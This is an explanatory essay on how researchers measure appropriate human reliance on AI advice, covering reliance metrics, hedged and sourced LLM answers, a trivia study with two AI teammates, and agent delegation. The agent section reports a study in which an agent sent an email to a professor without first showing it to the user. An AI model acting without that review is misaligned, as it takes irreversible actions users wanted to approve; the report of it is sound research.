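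Researchers have good reasons to use lay people. Experts are expensive and hard to find, and a study with eight radiologists can detect only very large effects. Lay participants can also show how people respond to an interface feature when they understand the task. Some researchers train them beforehand, but training does not usually give volunteers the skill of a professional. Every report should include how accurate participants are without the AI, so that readers can tell whether the results might apply to more skilled people.

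### One standard set of measures?

Raees and Papangelis want researchers to agree on standard, validated measures of appropriate reliance, mainly so that results can be compared. If one team reports over-reliance and another reports RAIR, nobody can tell whether their interventions had similar effects. Vereschak and colleagues add that the great variety of designs and measures makes results harder to replicate.

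A standard would also reduce the temptation to choose a measure after seeing the results. If an intervention does nothing, a researcher who tests it on six independent measures at the usual threshold of .05 has a 26% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁶). At a threshold of .0125, the chance is still about 7%. Measures of reliance overlap, so the true risk is usually lower, but it is still high enough that a single favourable result is weak evidence.

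The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis prints the formula for weight of advice upside down, apparently by mistake. With that formula, the person who moved from £100 to £130 after advice of £160 would score 2 instead of 0.5, and someone who ignored the advice would have no score, because the formula would divide by zero. An agreed set of definitions, with worked examples, would prevent such errors from spreading.

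The case against a single standard is that researchers ask different questions. A hospital that wants to know how many of an AI's mistakes will reach patients needs the share of all cases in which doctors follow wrong advice. A designer who wants to know whether an explanation helps people judge advice needs both RAIR and RSR. Someone writing a user guide may need to know whether readers can estimate the AI's accuracy. If all three had to report the same score, their papers would be easier to compare but less useful. Raees and Papangelis themselves say that measures may behave differently in different domains, and suggest choosing frameworks based on the intervention's goal.

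A reasonable compromise is for researchers to publish standardised data but choose their own main measure. For a two-stage experiment with two possible answers, eight counts are enough, one for each combination of right and wrong in the first answer, the advice and the final answer. Readers can calculate accuracy, over-reliance, RAIR, RSR and the switch rate from these counts. With more than two possible answers, researchers would have to publish the actual answers. They should also report the AI's normal accuracy, how many different mistakes participants saw, and what participants knew and stood to gain.

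Researchers would still name their main measure before collecting data and explain why it suits their question. If another measure then gave a different result, readers could see the conflict and work out its cause. But readers can't recover unrecorded beliefs from published counts, so researchers who want to draw conclusions about trust have to ask participants about it during the experiment.

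## Measures for AI that writes text or acts for the user

The eight counts require a first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer, each either right or wrong. A conversation with a chatbot may include none of these.

Suppose a guest cancels a hotel booking and asks a language model whether she can get her money back. The model replies with ten factual claims. Eight are right, including the main one, that the hotel owes her a refund. It gets the name of the relevant law wrong, and it gives her 30 days to claim when she has only 14. She writes to the hotel using five of the right claims and the wrong deadline. Her reliance could be scored in several ways:

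- If only the main conclusion counts, the advice was right and she followed it, so her reliance was appropriate.
- If one error makes the whole answer wrong, she over-relied.
- If each claim counts separately, she followed 1 of 2 wrong claims and left out 3 of 8 right ones, so her over-reliance is 50% and her under-reliance 38%.

The last score is less precise than it looks, because she may have believed all three claims she left out and thought the letter was long enough. And if she sends her claim on day 20, the deadline matters more than the other nine claims together.

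She also had no first answer, which is why she asked. A researcher could make her guess first, but she loses nothing by giving up a guess, so a high RAIR would show little about her judgement. If she then asks "Are you sure?" and the model changes the deadline to 14 days, the researcher must decide which reply to count as the advice.

### Judging reliance by its outcome

Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance as relying on a language model beyond its capabilities, either by accepting incorrect output or by delegating a decision inappropriately. They argue that existing measures fall short for three reasons: a conversation has no single moment of decision, a text can be partly right, and people use the same model for tasks with very different standards of success. Questions about careers or relationships may have no correct answer.

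They propose measuring how much of the model's text survives in the user's final version, for example by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. Researchers could also follow how much people adopt from one turn of the conversation to the next, and record how often they check what they are told. Where nobody can say which output is correct, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking at what happened to the user:

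| | She achieves her goal | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She relies on the model | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| She doesn't rely on it | Not classified | Under-reliance, if only relying on it would have worked |

With these definitions, researchers can study reliance on AI for letters, plans and personal advice, though the outcome may take weeks to appear. But the test for under-reliance is stricter than the test for over-reliance. A person under-relies only if the model would have made the difference between failure and success, but over-relies whenever they use it and fail, even if they would have failed without it.

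Suppose 100 people write to hotels for a refund with a model's help and 60 get one, while 50 of 100 people in a randomly chosen comparison group get one without the model. The definition counts the 40 people who used the model and got no refund as over-relying. Yet the model's help seems to have led to ten more refunds, and most of the 40 might have been refused anyway. Fok and Weld's objection to grading reliance by its outcome applies here too, since a hotel can unreasonably refuse a refund even when the letter is good.

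Ibrahim and colleagues propose these measures but don't test them. The language-model experiments they cite mostly use factual questions with two possible answers, which avoids the problem of text that is only partly right.

### Hedged answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model, which answered half the questions correctly. Participants could click on its sources or search the internet. Kim and colleagues had a group work without the AI instead of asking participants for a first answer, because they didn't expect people to know the answers.

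For one group, half the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Another group saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but". Participants rated the system's ability, benevolence and integrity (trust beliefs) and their wish to use it (trust intentions), both out of 5.

| | No AI | No hedging | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
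| Accuracy | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Trust beliefs | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Trust intentions | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Compared with no hedging, the first-person phrases significantly lowered agreement, confidence in the answers and trust intentions, and raised accuracy, but they had no significant effect on trust beliefs. Whether a researcher concluded that hedging reduced trust would therefore have depended on whether they used the intentions or the beliefs questionnaire.

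Because the AI was right on exactly half the questions, agreement and accuracy together give a rough estimate of how often people followed its wrong answers:

wrong answers followed = agreement − accuracy + 50%

This gives 67% without hedging, 52% with "I'm not sure" and 34% for people who never saw the AI. The figures are approximate because the averages come from separate statistical models. By the same method, people followed well over 90% of right answers with or without the first-person hedge. In their own exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also attributed the gain in accuracy to less over-reliance on wrong answers. If a third of people would have given the wrong answer anyway, the AI's errors raised the share of mistakes by about 33 percentage points without hedging and 18 with it.

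The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones. This would count as good calibration on a test that compares reliance with the AI's stated confidence, even though the hedged answers were no less accurate. The first-person phrases may have helped by prompting people to check other sources. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

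Later experiments have also found that ratings and behaviour respond differently. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or word parts increased agreement with a language model, but people's confidence in its responses didn't differ significantly between conditions. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) studied warnings about using language models for health information. People who saw structured warnings rated their trust at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for people who didn't. Both groups were about equally confident in deciding when to use the models, so the lower trust isn't evidence that people who saw the warnings had learned when to be careful.

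### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), the follow-up to Kim and colleagues' experiment, first had 16 people use ChatGPT freely to answer factual and mathematical questions. Their final answer matched ChatGPT's first reply in 33 of the 34 cases where that reply was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. They were slightly more confident in those nine wrong answers than in the 33 right ones (6.15 against 5.97 out of 7).

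In a larger experiment, 308 people answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, they saw one reply from a fictional model, which was right half the time. Each reply included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
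| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages people's accuracy on the questions the AI answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly. Explanations led people to follow more right answers and more wrong ones. Sources led them to follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and this difference in effect was significant (*p* = .002).

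In the first two rows, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the questions were hard. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. Many people would have chosen the wrong answer without any AI, so not all of the 78.2% was reliance.

The experiment had no trust scale, but participants rated how well each reply justified its answer. When the reply had an explanation and no sources, they rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. They were also slightly more confident in their own final answer when the explained reply was wrong (5.47) than when it was right (5.26). As with the longer explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, people became more confident without getting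 better at spotting errors.

### The denominator in a quiz with two AIs

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players in live tournaments. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers, confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The paper covers 1,440 such decisions.

Gor and colleagues give 3.9% for under-reliance, which is keeping a wrong answer when an AI had the right one. They give 1.7% for over-reliance, which is giving up a right answer for an AI's wrong one. These are strikingly low rates, but they depend on which cases count as opportunities to go wrong. The study's breakdown gives several others, and multiplying each rate by its number of cases gives the counts here:

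| Cases included | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong first answers | Under-reliance | 39 of 998 = 3.9% |
| Those the team was confident about | Under-reliance | 30 of 178 = 16.9% |
| Those that one AI agreed with | Under-reliance | 20 of 31 = 64.5% |
| All right first answers | Over-reliance | 11 of 666 = 1.7% |
| Those where the two AIs disagreed with each other | Over-reliance | 11 of 245 = 4.5% |
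| Those that neither AI agreed with | Over-reliance | 8 of 62 = 12.9% |

In 820 of the 998 cases in the first row, the team was unsure of its answer. Unsurprisingly, teams kept such answers only about 1% of the time. The 3.9% therefore mostly describes people who were looking for an answer, while the 16.9% describes people who had to change their minds.

The formulas printed in the paper count a wrong first answer only if the right one appeared somewhere in the AIs' output, and a right first answer only if at least one AI was wrong. But the headline denominators, 998 for wrong first answers and 666 for right ones, seem to include every case. They also add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions reported. In at least 359 of the 666 cases, both AIs must have agreed with the team's right answer. Without those cases, over-reliance would be between 3.6% and 4.5%.

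Under-reliance would rise too. The team's first answer was right on 42.8% of decisions, and the team or an AI was right on 81.2%, so an AI could have corrected about two-thirds of the wrong first answers. Dividing 3.9% by two-thirds gives an under-reliance rate of about 6%. On these estimates, under-reliance is still more common than over-reliance, but no longer twice as common.

With two AIs, a team can also make a mistake that neither formula counts, which is to switch from its own wrong answer to one AI's wrong answer when the other AI is right. This isn't under-reliance, because the team didn't keep its own answer, and it isn't over-reliance, because the team had no right answer to give up. When teams didn't know the answer and had to work out which AI to believe, they chose correctly 83.3% of the time.

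The teams did very well by the test of complementary performance. Their final accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 59.4% for an AI picked at random. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to pick would have scored 77.6%.

### Handing over, watching and approving

In the same tournaments, an AI could answer some questions for the team without asking. Teams could mute an AI to stop this and still see its suggestions on the other questions. A team could therefore take an AI's advice while refusing to let it act, and a single reliance rate would average these two kinds of reliance.

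Gor and colleagues compared the teams' muting with the best possible policy, chosen with full knowledge of the questions and the AIs' behaviour. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, together getting 79% of the possible gain. But 73% of muting decisions came later than they would have under the best policy. Muting too late is a form of over-reliance, because it leaves an AI free to act for too long, and it can't be measured from the team's record of accepting suggestions.

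Agents raise the same problem outside games. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching files or sending emails. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students do five tasks with an agent called OpenClaw, using a test email account and made-up documents. After each task, the students rated several things from 1 to 5:

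| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve actions | Need to supervise | Need to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 2.05 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 2.60 | 3.80 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 2.10 | 3.65 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 2.35 | 3.35 |

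The researchers told everyone to use the agent for every task, so the delegation rate was 100%. Participants wanted to approve the agent's actions significantly more for the email task than for any other, and they trusted the agent significantly less on it than on three of the other four. Their need to supervise and their need to verify didn't differ significantly between tasks, though a study of 20 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

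Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want control when an action is irreversible and visible to others. They had rated the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, but there the agent only reported its findings and left the decision to the student. They call the reaction to the email *delegation regret*, meaning that people accept the result but wish the agent hadn't acted without permission. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have stopped for a review first.

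Students also thought the agent did the email task least well, which may explain part of the drop in trust. The approval scores are preferences that students stated after the agent had sent an email without showing it to anyone, so they don't measure how carefully the students would have read a draft. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed in too many ways to isolate one cause.

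Wanting to approve an action is compatible with trusting the agent. Suppose 2% of its emails contain a serious mistake, the user would catch nine in ten of these by reading the draft, and reading costs her 50p worth of time. Reading is worthwhile if

0.02 × 0.9 × (cost of a mistake) > £0.50

or whenever a mistake would cost more than about £28. An embarrassing email to a professor may well meet that condition, while a bad schedule that she can delete probably won't. She could believe the agent is equally reliable at both tasks and sensibly ask to approve only one.

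Suppose now that three users each hand over 100 emails, of which the agent gets 10 wrong:

| | Handed over | Approved | Wrong emails sent | Good emails stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the agent send everything | 100 | No approval step | 10 | 0 |
| Approves without reading | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Reads every draft | 100 | 88 | 2 | 4 |

All three users delegate equally. The second has more formal control than the first but prevents no more mistakes. A researcher would need to measure supervision, by recording what the second user opened and for how long, to distinguish her from someone who read every draft and missed the errors.

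### What the new measures would count as appropriate

| Measure | What would count as appropriate | A case it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checking sources | Checking claims that are doubtful or costly to get wrong, and acting on the result | Someone opens a link without reading it |
| Editing | Changing what is wrong and keeping what is right | Someone rewrites the style and keeps the error |
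| Partial adoption | Using the right claims and not the wrong ones | Someone leaves out a true claim she doesn't need |
| Approval decisions | Approving good actions and stopping bad ones | Someone approves a good action without looking |

Checking sources is a sign of appropriate trust only if people use what they find. In 11 cases in the free conversations with ChatGPT, people answered correctly even though the AI was wrong, and in 7 of those they had checked sources. But in 4 of the 30 cases where they checked, they still ended up with the AI's wrong answer. In the larger experiment, when a reply came with sources but no explanation, people clicked on at least one source for 28.2% of the AI's right answers and 27.9% of its wrong ones. These similar rates don't necessarily mean that people checked carelessly, since they often can't tell that an answer is wrong until they check it.

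Measured rates of checking also depend on how researchers record it. In the experiment on medical questions, when answers were unhedged, the estimated rate of clicking on links was 2.7%, but people said they had used the linked sources for 74.7% of questions. Much of this gap comes from the statistical model. The raw figures across the groups were 31% to 35% for clicks and 64% to 72% for reported use. Kim and colleagues suggest that some people read only the titles of the links and counted this as reading the sources. That kind of checking would not appear in a click log, but a questionnaire would exaggerate it.

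Edit distance needs even more care. If the guest copies the model's whole answer about her refund but changes "30 days" to "14 days", she corrects the most important error by altering one word. If she rewrites the whole answer in her own words but keeps "30 days", a low similarity score will make her seem independent of the model. Edit distance measures how much of the model's text she used, so it can't show whether her trust was appropriate unless someone has marked which parts of the answer were wrong.

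Researchers can record how serious an error is as well as where it occurs. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people rated the accuracy of genuine answers, answers with minor hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact) and answers with major ones. For partial adoption, a researcher could similarly weight each claim by the harm it would do. If the wrong deadline has a weight of 10 and the wrong name of the law a weight of 1, the guest who copied only the deadline has taken on 10/11 (91%) of the possible harm, instead of 50%. Researchers may choose different weights, but if they publish them, readers can recalculate the score.

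Approval decisions come closest to the older measures, because the user accepts or rejects each action the agent proposes. A researcher can mix bad actions with good ones and count how many of each people reject. However, the researcher must be able to establish which actions are good, and people may reject an action for reasons unrelated to its quality. A user who rejects a good email because she would rather phone is counted as under-relying on the agent, even though she was entitled to make that choice.
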